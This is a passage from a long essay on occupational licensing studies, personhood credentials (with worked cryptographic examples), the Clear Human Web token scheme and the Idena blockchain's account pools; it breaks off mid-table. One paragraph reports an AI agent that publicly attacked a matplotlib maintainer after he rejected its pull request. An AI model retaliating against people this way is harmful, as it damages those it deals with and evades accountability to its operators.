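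In December 2018 a federal magistrate judge, Stacie Beckerman, ruled largely for Järlström on First Amendment free-speech grounds. He could publish and discuss his theory and call himself an engineer, and the judge struck down Oregon's restriction on the word "engineer". The state could still reserve the title "professional engineer" and the practice of engineering for licence holders. NSPE points out that the ruling did not cover paid or contracted work for an authority if the authority would change its traffic lights without a licensed engineer reviewing the change and taking responsibility for it.

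In February 2020 the Institute of Transportation Engineers voted to recommend Järlström's formula, according to the Institute for Justice's *Oregon Engineer Makes History With New Traffic Light Timing Formula* (2020). The board's rule had kept out a correction that specialists could check and eventually adopted. This is one case, publicised by the winning side's lawyers, and most letters to engineering boards about traffic lights are presumably less useful. But under the court's ruling, a city does not need to know in advance which letters are good, because anyone may propose a formula and a licensed engineer can take responsibility for it before the city changes the lights.

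## Do licences predict good work? Home repair, teaching and midwifery

Serious engineering failures are rare, but plumbers, teachers and midwives do large numbers of similar jobs whose results economists can compare. Economists can therefore test whether a licence predicts good work in these occupations and whether stricter licensing laws improve the work customers get. The answers differ a lot between occupations.

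### Two theories of licensing

The argument for licensing starts with buyers who cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. A homeowner can see that the lights work but not whether the wiring behind the wall is safe. If customers cannot tell careful electricians from careless ones, both can charge about the same price. Careful work takes longer, so the careful electricians have a reason to leave the trade. A licence can prevent this by setting a minimum standard that careless electricians do not meet.

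Critics argue that licensing keeps out competitors whether or not they are any good. This raises prices and leads some customers to choose worse alternatives, such as doing their own wiring. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) add in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* that licence holders who face less competition may have less reason to do good work.

Both arguments predict higher prices, and nearly every study finds them. The real disagreement is about quality, which is harder to measure.

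### What buyers on a home-repair website look at

The most detailed evidence comes from *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024), which analyses the internal records of a large American website for home repairs and improvements. A customer describes a job, and professionals reply with a price. Beside each reply, the customer sees the professional's average star rating, number of reviews and, in some cases, a badge showing that the website has checked the professional's licence.

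In the working-paper version, Farronato and colleagues (2020) compared professionals' chances of winning a job just before and just after the badge appeared. Comparing professionals who had the badge with those who didn't would prove little, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. The website usually took about six days to check a submitted licence, and customers could not see the licence during that time. The website's employees said the delay did not depend on who the professional was.

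The badge made no detectable difference to a professional's chance of winning a job. The estimates cannot rule out an effect of about one percentage point, on a website where 7% of bids led to a recorded hire. A professional's first review, typically five stars, raised the chance by 2.8 points. In the most thorough of several further analyses, which also accounted for prices and ratings, the badge was worth less than a $5 discount on a $200 quote, or about as much as an extra 0.06 of a star in the professional's rating.

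Buyers may ignore licences without thinking them useless. NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses* (2020) points out that they may assume everyone on the website obeys the law. Farronato and colleagues also surveyed about 5,200 people who had recently hired someone to work on their homes. Fewer than 1% gave licensing as one of their main reasons for choosing that person, and 37% did not know whether the job required a licence. Yet 53% favoured a licensing law for the work and only 16% opposed one. People who trust the state to keep out dangerous electricians may see no need to check for a licence themselves.

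So the badge result is good evidence about what persuades buyers, but weak evidence about who does better work.

### Stricter rules, higher prices and the same ratings

To study quality, Farronato and colleagues compared states. They gave each state's rules for each occupation a score that combined the required fees, exams, minimum age, schooling and experience. A house painter in Massachusetts, about one standard deviation below the average score, only had to pay $250. A pest controller in Oregon, close to the average, had to be 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. A plumber in Rhode Island, about one standard deviation above, had to be 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years of experience.

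Where the rules were one standard deviation stricter, customers received 2.2% fewer quotes and paid 3.2% more. They were no more likely to leave a five-star review or to use the website again. Farronato and colleagues got almost the same results in an appendix to the published version, where they repeated the analysis using customers' descriptions of each job, in case customers in strict states had bigger houses or harder jobs. About 48% of hires led to a five-star review, and the appendix's figures make it unlikely that rules one standard deviation stricter would raise that share by more than about half a percentage point.

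The study left out occupations in states that had no state licence for them, so it compares only stricter with looser licensing and cannot show what would happen if a state abolished a licence.

### Faults that customers cannot see

Ratings are a poor test of safety. Customers judge what they can see soon after the job ends, but bad wiring may start a fire ten years later, and a leaking gas pipe endangers the neighbours too. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their data might miss very rare disasters. If one job in 10,000 went badly wrong and a stricter rule halved that rate, the roughly 150,000 hires in the appendix would include seven or eight disasters instead of 15. That difference could easily be chance, even if customers reported every disaster.

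In a later study of New York restaurants, described in *Regulation of and with Digital Platforms* (Farronato, 2025), online reviews were informative about pests and food handling but not about workers' hygiene. This makes sense, since diners may notice a mouse but can't tell whether the cook washed their hands.

Uber has better data, because it records how its drivers drive as well as what passengers think of them. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares licensed drivers from New York City with unlicensed ones from New Jersey, and also covers Houston, which dropped its licensing requirement. Uber tends to send the nearest driver, so whether a passenger gets a licensed one is close to random. Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensed drivers got better ratings or drove better. In Houston, the drivers who joined after the change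 differed markedly from the licensed ones in age and experience, but their ratings and driving were indistinguishable.

An earlier dissertation on the same places had less consistent results. According to reviews by the US Department of Labor, licensed drivers in New Jersey had lower ratings but better safety indicators than unlicensed ones, while the reverse was true in Houston. The newer study is probably the better guide to what licensing does, but the dissertation is a reason not to treat a high rating as proof of safe driving.

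Uber also screens drivers itself. It checks criminal and driving records, and drivers whose ratings stay low risk losing access to the app, according to Stanford's business school. So Hall and colleagues found that a city licence added little to those checks. Licensing might help more in a city where nobody screened drivers.

### Requests that nobody accepts

Besides raising prices, licensing leaves some customers unable to find a professional. Blair and Fisher (2022), in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, studied 21 million requests on HomeAdvisor, a website that sells customers' requests to professionals as sales leads, and found that about 40% were not accepted by any professional.

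Blair and Fisher compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where one state required a licence for a task and the other did not. The licence reduced the share of requests that a professional accepted by 13.9 percentage points, or 25%. After New Jersey began licensing swimming-pool contractors in 2019, the share accepted there fell by 10.2 points, or 16%, relative to other states. Their earlier draft, *Occupational Licensing and the Digital Economy* (2021), found that the shortage was worst in sparsely populated areas.

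They conclude that licensing did not benefit consumers, because people did not search more often for tasks that required a licence. This inference is much weaker than the rest of their argument. If customers cannot see faults, and many do not know whether a job requires a licence, they would not search more even if licensing made the work safer.

Most of the data also end when a professional accepts the request, so Blair and Fisher could not tell how many of the missing workers were competent. The law is meant to keep out dangerous plumbers, so turning one away is an exclusion error only if the plumber is good. Fisher was also chief economist at Angi, which owns HomeAdvisor and earns less when fewer professionals buy leads. That does not make the figures wrong, but a replication by outsiders would be useful.

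### Teachers with and without certificates

Quality is easier to measure in schools, where pupils take tests every year. *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) covers maths and reading teachers in New York City. The city had too few certified applicants, so it hired many people by other routes. Some had no certificate. Teaching Fellows took a seven-week summer course and worked towards a certificate while teaching. Teach for America, a selective non-profit, recruited people who committed to teach for two years. Others came from abroad with foreign certificates.

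The table gives the difference in test scores, in standard deviations, between each group's pupils and the pupils of regularly certified teachers. All the figures allow for teachers' years of experience.

| Teacher's route | Maths, unadjusted | Maths, adjusted for pupils, class and school | Reading, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Teaching Fellow | −0.20 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
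| Teach for America | −0.28 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Recruited abroad | −0.48 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

Pupils whose teachers lacked the regular certificate had much lower unadjusted scores, but those teachers tended to work in poorer schools, with pupils who were already behind. The differences almost vanished once Kane and colleagues adjusted for each pupil's earlier scores and background, and for who else was in the class and school. Comparing the merge rates of vouched and unvouched programmers could mislead in the same way if the two groups attempt different kinds of change.

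Teachers with the same certificate differed from one another far more than the certificate groups did. Among new elementary school maths teachers, lasting differences in effectiveness had a standard deviation of 0.12 in each group (certified teachers, uncertified teachers and Teaching Fellows). Across all elementary maths teachers, the best quarter raised scores by about 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter, roughly ten times any gap between certificates. A randomly chosen certified teacher would be better at teaching maths than a randomly chosen uncertified one about half the time. If Teach for America's recruits vary as much as the others, a randomly chosen recruit would be better than a randomly chosen certified teacher about 54% of the time.

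Kane and colleagues recommend judging teachers by their first two years in the classroom instead. A class's results depend partly on the teacher's lasting skill and partly on things that change from year to year, such as a disruptive pupil. If *s* is the standard deviation of lasting skill and *n* that of everything else, then the share of the variation in teachers' average results over *t* classes that reflects lasting skill is

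*s*² / (*s*² + *n*²/*t*)

For new elementary maths teachers, *s* is 0.12 and *n* works out at about 0.17, so the share is about a third after one class and a half after two. Test results are therefore far more informative than the certificate, but a school that relied on them would still misjudge many teachers, and weak teachers would have taught two classes of children before the school had both sets of results. Tying jobs to test scores could also encourage teachers to neglect other subjects or to cheat, as Kane and colleagues acknowledge.

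These results cover only people the city had chosen, so they do not show that anyone can teach. Fewer than 15% of applicants to the Teaching Fellows programme ended up in a classroom. The certificate added almost nothing to what the city learned while hiring. Farronato and colleagues do cite a study in which stricter rules improved teaching, mainly in high-income areas.

### Midwives before and after licensing

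The best evidence for licensing comes from the early twentieth century, when about 700 American women died for every 100,000 live births. Most women gave birth at home, attended by one doctor or midwife, and many midwives had no formal training. The leading cause of maternal death was puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could carry on their hands and clothes.

Anderson and colleagues compared death rates before and after states began requiring midwives to have a licence, using data from 1900 to 1940. They found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 50 fewer deaths per 100,000 births at the earlier death rate. Hygiene might have been improving anyway in the states that passed these laws, so the researchers also looked at deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth. They found no sign that general improvements in hygiene explained the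 fall.

The benefit to midwives' own patients was presumably larger than 8%, because midwives attended only about half of births in 1900 and 11–13% by 1935. Unlike the rules that Farronato and colleagues studied, these laws also applied to a trade that had previously been open to everyone, and a trade's first requirement may well do more good than one added to several others.

It is less clear which requirement saved lives. California, Washington and Wisconsin required a midwifery school diploma and an examination, while Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. Training is a likely explanation. Anderson and colleagues cite research on rural Norway in which a 10% increase in trained midwives was associated with 13% fewer maternal deaths. But a state could regulate hygiene without licensing, as North Carolina did when it required midwives to wash their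 hands long before it licensed them.

A licence does not ensure good work if the training behind it is poor. Most states licensed doctors by 1900, yet studies from the period found that mothers were more likely to die if a doctor attended them than if a trained midwife did. Doctors may have seen more of the difficult births, but they also overused forceps and brought infections from their other patients.

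A modern midwifery licence has had quite different effects from the older laws, which took away the choice of an unlicensed midwife. Kiser studied births between 1989 and 2021 in states that began to license midwives who are not nurses, which gave women an additional choice. Home births rose by 20–30%, with little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies.

### Workers whom employers underestimate

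A licence can also help its holder get fair treatment. Employers who know little about an applicant may rely on stereotypes about race or sex. A licence gives them better information, so it should most help the people they would otherwise underestimate. The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung have found evidence of this. Blair and Fisher, summarising this and other research, report that licences raise wages by about 6% on average, and by more for women and minorities.

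These gains go only to people who get the licence. Blair and Chung also found that licensing an occupation reduces its share of workers by 27%, according to NBER's *New Frontiers in Occupational Licensing Research*. Blair and Fisher say the reduction is smaller among women and minorities. Still, licensing has clearly hurt some groups. Farronato and colleagues give the example of Vietnamese manicurists, who had customers but could not meet the licensing standards.

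Still, an examination has one advantage over the vouching schemes that some software projects use. A stranger can pass it without knowing anybody.

### When a record predicts better

A record of past work is informative when results are frequent and visible. A midwife's record would have been nearly useless. At 700 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, a midwife who attended 50 births a year would lose a mother about once every three years, and one who was twice as dangerous would lose two in that time. Families could not have distinguished a dangerous midwife from an unlucky one until many women had died. They could have judged a midwife better by knowing that she had learned to keep her hands clean.

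A licence is therefore most likely to predict good work where basic training is scarce and mistakes do severe harm but customers cannot see them. Midwifery in 1900 met all of these conditions. Teaching in New York did not, because the city screened its applicants and had test results every year. Home repair meets them for some tasks and not others, which is an argument for licensing particular tasks instead of whole trades. Colorado already does this to some extent. Blair and Fisher note that it requires a licence to install a water heater but not to clear a blocked drain.

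Most code and research papers are closer to teaching than to midwifery, since other people can examine each contribution and learn over time how good its author's work is. A hidden security flaw is an exception, because it can do great harm before anyone notices. A licence might help prevent flaws caused by ignorance, but it would do little against a well-trained attacker. It would also be a weaker predictor of good work if the holder passed the examination unaided and then let a machine do the work.

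Relying on records is hard on newcomers. On the home-repair website, Farronato and colleagues found that the hiring rate for professionals without reviews was close to zero, which is partly why a first review was worth so much. They could not detect any extra benefit from the badge for professionals who had never won a job on the website, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. A licence ought to help these people most, and the published study finds some evidence that buyers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

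## The personhood credential proposal: proving one is a person without saying who

Licences and star ratings belong to named people because customers and courts need to know whom to hire or fine. The organisers of an online survey only need to know that each answer comes from a different human being, and checking passports would reveal far more than that. In August 2024, 32 authors from technology companies, universities and non-profit groups proposed a digital credential that would let organisers confirm this without learning anything else about the respondents.

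In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s, but argue that AI has made such credentials urgent. Three of them worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, an existing system that scans people's irises. They disclose this connection and say they endorse no particular system.

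### Two requirements and two assumptions

A personhood credential has to meet two requirements:

- **Credential limits.** Each issuer gives at most one credential to each eligible person. The issuer also makes it hard to keep using someone else's credential, for example by letting credentials expire or by checking the holder again from time to time.
- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** The holder appears at each service under a pseudonym that exists only there. Nobody can connect one person's pseudonyms at different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

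Enforcing a limit means recognising people who come back, which seems to conflict with privacy. The cryptography avoids this conflict by making recognition possible only within a single service.

The proposal also assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline, which would let it enrol by itself, or break strong cryptography, which would let it fake a credential. Neither assumption depends on what machines can write, which is why the idea appeals to venues that can no longer recognise machine text.

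### Enrolment and use, step by step

Adler and colleagues leave the details open but sketch one way to build the system:

1. The applicant gives the issuer evidence of being a person who has not enrolled before.
2. The applicant's phone picks a long random number, the secret *s*, and computes a public key from it. Going from the secret to the public key is easy, but there should be no practical way to go back.
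3. The issuer adds the public key to a published list of valid keys. It never sees *s*.
4. When the person opens an account somewhere, the phone computes a pseudonym, *P* = *F*(*s*, service name), and sends it to the service.
5. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I know a secret that matches one of the keys on the list, and I computed *P* from that secret and this service's name."
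6. The service checks the proof and searches its own records for *P*. If *P* is not there, it opens the account.

An issuer can sign the secret in a disguised form, without seeing it, instead of keeping a list. The holder later proves that the secret behind *P* has a valid signature. The other steps stay the same.

*F* is a fixed formula with two useful properties. The same inputs always give the same output, and without the secret the outputs look like random numbers. In this invented example, Ana and Ben each hold one credential:

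| Attempt | Pseudonym the service receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana joins a forum | 83K2 | New, so the forum opens an account |
| Ana tries to join the forum again | 83K2 | Already there, so the forum refuses |
| Ben joins the forum | M40T | New, so the forum opens an account |
| Ana joins a survey panel | QW71 | New, so the panel opens an account |

The forum catches Ana's second attempt because her secret and the forum's name have not changed. She cannot make up another pseudonym, because the proof has to show that *P* came from a secret on the list. If the forum and the panel compare records, they find 83K2 and QW71, with nothing to connect them. The issuer cannot help them, because it doesn't know *s*. The phone has to pick the secret because an issuer that picked it could compute Ana's pseudonym at every service.

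The credential hides Ana only among the other people on the same list. If the issuer has enrolled ten million people, the forum learns almost nothing about her, but if it has enrolled fifty, the forum learns that she is one of the fifty. She can also give herself away, for example by using the same email address or browser at both services.

### Limits per person

A service can also limit how often each person does something. To enforce arXiv's cap of two papers a month, the formula could include the month and a number that has to be 1 or 2. Each author could then produce two valid pseudonyms for October and would have to reuse one to submit a third paper. Opening a second arXiv account would not get around the cap, although co-authors could still take turns submitting. The same method lets a forum allow each person three accounts that nobody can link to each other, but in this simple version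 the forum cannot remove all three when the person misuses one.

A limit per person matters most when an attacker needs many accounts. If a service accepts credentials from *m* issuers and allows one account per credential, each person can open at most *m* accounts. An attacker who wants *N* accounts therefore needs at least *N*/*m* people. This is what it would have meant for some attacks described earlier, if each account could send one comment or answer:

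| Attack | False entries | People needed with one issuer | People needed with three issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry campaign against net neutrality | 8.5 million | 8.5 million | 2.8 million |
| One teenager's comments for net neutrality | 7.7 million | 7.7 million | 2.6 million |
| Changing the leader in a close 2024 election poll | 10 to 52 | 10 to 52 | 4 to 18 |

The credential would have made it practically impossible to submit fake net neutrality comments in those numbers. It would do much less to protect the poll, because almost anyone can find 18 people willing to help.

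The bound is sometimes too pessimistic. If two states issue credentials only to their own residents, few people can hold both, so accepting the second state's credentials hardly helps an attacker. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used it elsewhere. But both approaches limit people's choice of issuer, which Adler and colleagues want to preserve to keep any one issuer from becoming too powerful.

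### Handing the credential to someone else, or to an agent

An attacker could use people only to authenticate and have an AI do the work. Van Deventer (2024), writing on a mailing list for designers of digital credentials, imagined farms of such people. He asked whether a limit of perhaps two uses an hour and ten a day would help, and how anyone could enforce it.

Adler and colleagues expect such farms too, and rely mainly on each service to limit how many accounts a person can open. If a forum allows only one account per person, someone who lends out their credential there gives up their own account. But the same person could lend it for use at a thousand different services. None of the services would notice, because the privacy protection that stops them from tracking users across services also hides this lending.

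The proposal allows people to delegate to AI agents. An agent could show that a person is behind it, and a service that suspends the person's credential would stop all of that person's agents. DiResta, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, describes a case where this might have helped. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. When the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him as weak and insecure. Its operator was hard to identify and never had to take responsibility.

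If matplotlib had required a personhood credential, its maintainers could have blocked the operator without learning the operator's name. Shambaugh would still have had nobody to sue, and he could not have used the credential to judge the quality of the code, which the agent insisted was good.

### Checking that an applicant is new

The mathematics limits each secret to one pseudonym, but the issuer must ensure that each person has only one secret. Issuers can do this in three main ways.

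An issuer can rely on existing documents, such as passports or tax numbers, if the state limits how many of them a person can have. The issuer can record that a passport has been used without recording which key its owner received. It can instead compare fingerprints, faces or irises with those of everyone already enrolled. This works for people without documents, but some people's features can't be scanned reliably, and nobody can replace a fingerprint after a data breach.

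A credential system can also rely on existing members to vouch for applicants. Vouching is good evidence that an applicant exists but poor evidence that they haven't already enrolled, because colleagues may vouch for someone under one name and a chess club may vouch for the same person under another. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explores another method, "pseudonym parties", in which people gather in person at different places at the same time and each receive one token. This works because nobody can be in two places at once.

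Even a good check can fail if an attacker swaps something after the check but before the credential is issued, for example by having one person's body scanned and another person's key added to the list. *BioBind* (2026) is designed to close this gap by tying the duplicate search, the new database entry and the credential to the same scan.

If Ana loses her phone, she loses her secret *s*, and a new credential with a new secret gives her a new pseudonym everywhere. If replacements are easy to get, people banned from the forum can return by claiming to have lost their phones. To cancel the old key first, the issuer needs to know which key was Ana's, which makes the system less private. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or short expiry dates. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it also lets banned users return unless the renewed credential keeps the old secret.

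### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, tries to build something similar mostly from existing tools. The design starts from the digital identity that European Union countries are due to offer their residents in a phone wallet. Once per period, a person shows this identity to an issuer and receives *k* anonymous tokens. The person's browser spends one token to open a session at a website. The site checks the issuer's signature and refuses any token it has already received.

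The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, using a blind signature. In a toy example with small numbers, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 private. To sign a number, it raises the number to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3 and dividing by 33, which should leave the original number as the remainder.

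1. Ana's browser picks the token 5 and a random disguise, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 33, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs 7 and returns the result, 28.
3. The browser removes the disguise by dividing 28 by 2. This gives 14, a valid signature on the token.
4. Ana visits a site, which receives 5 and 14. The site calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 33, so it accepts the token.

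The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the site sees only 5 and 14. With a different disguise, the same 7 could have hidden a different token, so the issuer could not work out which token it signed even with unlimited computing power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

If a site accepts several issuers, one person can open at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … sessions there in each period, where *k*₁ is the number of tokens they get from the first issuer, and so on. But an issuer cannot see where people use their tokens, so it must give each person enough for all the sites they visit. If it gives everyone 300 a month, one person can appear at a single site as 300 visitors. That might be enough for a newspaper that wants to keep out anonymous crawlers, but it would be useless for a poll. The site also cannot ban anyone, because it has no pseudonym to recognise them by.

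The limit is weaker still in practice. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and current plans for the wallets let people delete a pseudonym and create another. Each new pseudonym gives its owner another *k* tokens. Porcelli acknowledges this and accepts that comments, edits and votes need something closer to Adler and colleagues' design, with one pseudonym per person at each site. The wallets cannot yet produce the proofs that design would need.

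Another danger is a dishonest issuer, which could sign tokens for machines or use a different signing key for each person so that the key identifies them. Browsers can prevent this identification by accepting only keys on a public list. Stopping an issuer from signing tokens for machines is harder, and depends on how quickly whoever runs the list removes the issuer.

### Adding a reputation

A personhood credential alone would let a software project cap pull requests, but it would not indicate whether they were likely to be good. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of credential, which people issue to one another to record real-world dealings and reputation. Combined with zero-knowledge proofs, these credentials could allow a system like Vouch without public usernames, in which a newcomer could prove that trusted people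 vouch for them without saying which people.

The framework also defines exactly what such a system should guarantee, including resistance to Sybil attacks and pseudonyms that nobody can link, and gives constructions that meet these definitions. Without precise definitions, designers can use the word "anonymous" for quite different levels of protection. But a proof about the cryptography cannot show that an issuer checked passports properly or that two people who vouched for each other had ever met.

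### If AI can break the cryptography

In 2024 Adler and colleagues could reasonably write that neither people nor AI knew an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems on which cryptography relies. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased AI models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

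Nobody outside a small group can therefore say which credential designs the findings affect. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. That is reassuring for the Clear Human Web, because Porcelli's tokens use a form of RSA, but the evidence is a press report about unpublished research.

The damage would depend on which part of a system failed:

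- An attacker who could forge the issuer's signature could create any number of people who do not exist. The limit per person would be gone, and services might not notice for some time, because the forgeries would look valid.
- An attacker who could work out secrets from public keys could take over every credential on a published list. They could also compute each holder's pseudonym at every service. If the issuer had recorded who registered which key, they could attach names as well.
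- An attacker who could forge zero-knowledge proofs could get in without any credential, but would not necessarily learn anything about honest users.

Issuers could restore the limit by switching to new algorithms and giving everyone new keys, at considerable expense, but the loss of privacy would be permanent because anyone who had kept old records could still connect the pseudonyms in them. Blind RSA tokens are safer in this respect because someone who broke RSA could forge tokens but still could not trace old ones, for the same reason the issuer in the toy example could not.

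Switching algorithms may also be slow. The US post-quantum standards cover encryption keys and ordinary signatures, so designers of personhood credentials would need to adapt them or find other methods for blind signatures and private proofs. The assumption that AI cannot break strong cryptography now looks too simple. The proposal depends on issuers being able to replace weak algorithms before attackers can exploit them.

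### If applicants never appear in person

The assumption about the offline world is safer, but only if enrolment includes an offline step. A passport can provide that step without the applicant meeting the issuer, because its owner had to deal with a passport office to get it. A modern passport has a chip with data that the state has signed, so reading the chip is good evidence that a person exists.

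A photograph of the passport is much weaker evidence, because AI can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding an identity card. Adler and colleagues warn that official US guidance still suggested asking people to move their heads on a video call, a movement AI can now imitate. Yet according to DiResta, many private companies issue credentials after this kind of check. Their credentials may formally meet the limit but rely on a test that machines can pass.

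### Access, free speech and the power of issuers

Adler and colleagues say about 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and older people may find frequent checks frustrating. They suggest that services require credentials only for extra features, so that people without one keep basic access. That is sensible for a social network but not for a vote or a survey, where each answer is either counted or left out.

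They also worry that people will speak less freely if they doubt their anonymity, even when the mathematics protects it. A hostile government could silence critics by making credentials hard to get. And an optional credential may not stay optional. Adler and colleagues argue that once trustworthy operators verify their AI agents, people will suspect agents without verification. This would help a marketplace avoid fraud, but people without credentials could face the same suspicion. A dissident who refuses to enrol could look like a bot, and the authors accept that readers might dismiss what such a person says as disinformation.

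The most fundamental criticism concerns who gets to certify that someone is a person. Daniel Hardman, in the message van Deventer was replying to, argued that the proposal confuses personhood with identity, since a criminal with a hundred fake passports is still a person. He would have people, rather than institutions, issue credentials to one another whenever they meet, for example on a plane or at a concert, and would let everyone collect thousands of them.

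Hardman is right about the distinction, but the alternative shows only that somebody is human. A pollster needs to recognise when the same person answers twice, and thousands of such credentials do not help with that. Hardman also concedes that a stranger has little reason to believe other strangers' credentials. As a compromise, he proposes that governments train and accredit individual officials, who would then certify people in their own names.

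Hardman (2025) quotes a reply from Manu Sporny, one of Adler's co-authors, who agreed that governments should not be the only source of such credentials but expected them to be "a primary source for some time to come". SpruceID, where another co-author works, proposes letting anyone become an issuer, so that none can abuse its position. This protects users, but it raises *m*. A service that accepted every issuer would have almost no limit per person, so it would have to choose among them, which would give power to large services instead.

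Privacy also depends on details that users never see. If a service contacts the issuer to check whether a credential is still valid, the issuer learns where its holder is, as the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* explains. Moro (2026) writes that the default formats for Europe's wallets "fall short of true cryptographic unlinkability". A government could describe its system as a personhood credential even if the system tracks people.

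### What prospective users said

For *Personhood Credentials* (2025), Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, in October 2024. They showed participants a short video about the credentials, then discussed six uses, including banking, social media and background checks for jobs. Participants also sketched their own designs.

Some participants saw a clear benefit. One woman who earned much of her income from online studies thought bots were taking places that should have gone to her, and a keen gamer was tired of playing against them. Others preferred risks they already understood. One said of iris scans, "I don't exactly know how much privacy I have", and would rather keep using email. Another feared that an employer who saw only the credential would learn about a criminal record. A well-designed system would prevent that, but people who don't believe it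 may still refuse to enrol.

The interviews help identify people's worries, but they cannot show how many would refuse. Two-thirds of the participants had a background in technology and 87% had a degree, so the general public may well find the idea more confusing. Ide and Sharma also recruited partly through online research platforms, where people are used to proving who they are.

Participants generally preferred to base the credential on a government identity document, but not for social media. In *Verifying Humanness*, a later presentation covering 27 participants, Ide and Sharma report that government was the most trusted issuer overall. For social media, people preferred private companies with some oversight, and one participant did not want "another layer of surveillance just to log into Instagram". To satisfy all of them, a service would have to accept several issuers, and each added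 issuer could give an attacker another account for every person the attacker recruited.

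## Idena: verified people whose accounts others controlled

Personhood credentials were still a proposal in 2024, but Idena, a smaller system launched in August 2019, was already trying to give each person one account. Idena is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together with no company in charge. Most blockchains give more influence and more new coins to people with more computing power or money. Idena's rule was one person, one vote, one reward, and its designers saw the equal payments as a kind of basic income.

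*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) is the best account of what happened and covers the period up to May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens. Ohlhaver holds none and received no payment for the paper.

### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena used timed picture puzzles to verify people, instead of documents or body scans. Newcomers needed an invitation, and then everyone had to be online at the same time, once every one to three weeks, to solve six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed four pictures in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example in which someone mixes flour with other ingredients, fries the dough and ends up with pancakes. Members made the puzzles themselves from pairs of random words, and the answer that a large majority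 chose counted as correct. Members needed four successful rounds to reach the full status of "human".

The puzzles were meant to keep out software. Everyone had to solve them at the same time, which was meant to stop people from holding more than one account, since someone with two accounts had to solve twelve puzzles in the same two minutes. Based on anecdotes, Ohlhaver and colleagues think that a few quick people managed two accounts and very few managed three. Pseudonym parties also require everyone to take part at the same time, but Idena's members did so from home, where nobody could see who was with them or who was paying them.

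### The deposit

Whoever knows an account's private key, a long secret number, controls the account. To discourage people from selling their keys, Idena locked up 20% of each account's earnings, which the owner could withdraw only by closing the account.

Suppose Ana has a deposit worth $50 and sells her key to Ben for $100. She still has a copy, so a minute later she can close the account, take back the deposit and leave with $150. Ben can foresee this and should refuse to buy. In *IIP-4*, a proposal to change Idena's rules, the developer midenaio (2022) argues that large deposits prevent trade in accounts for this reason. Ben would also have to keep solving puzzles, because an account that failed before reaching full status lost its whole deposit.

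The deposit works only if the person who solves the puzzles knows the key. But an operator can create the account, keep the key, and pay someone to solve the puzzles in each round. That person cannot take the deposit. Some operators did this with altered copies of Idena's software that hid the key from users.

### Following the money

Idena's public transactions show that, as the network grew, groups of accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same moment. The money then went to currency exchanges and never came back. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to solve puzzles or find others to solve them. The team put watermarks on the puzzles to alert such people, with little effect.

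In March 2021 Idena decided to make the pools visible by letting accounts officially join one. A pool's operator ran one computer for all its accounts and controlled most of their rewards, but in return the whole pool got only one vote. The change also made pools much cheaper to run. Previously each account had needed its own computer to earn the full rewards, and *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022) puts the cost of renting one at $7–10 a month. An operator with 1,000 accounts could therefore cut a monthly bill of $7,000–10,000 to about $10. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network to 27%.

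Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. Members did not have to give the operator their keys to join a pool, so the researchers looked for signs that the operator had them anyway:

- Many accounts joined or closed at the same moment, or one straight after another.
- Accounts sent the operator rewards they had earned before joining, when the operator had not yet done anything for them.
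- The operator kept the rewards or sent them to an exchange.
- When an account closed, its deposit went to the operator.

All 31 pools had the simultaneous transactions and the deposits going to operators, and the other signs were unclear in only two. The researchers then treated pools that sent money to each other as having the same operator, which left 23 operators.

| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
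|---|---|---|
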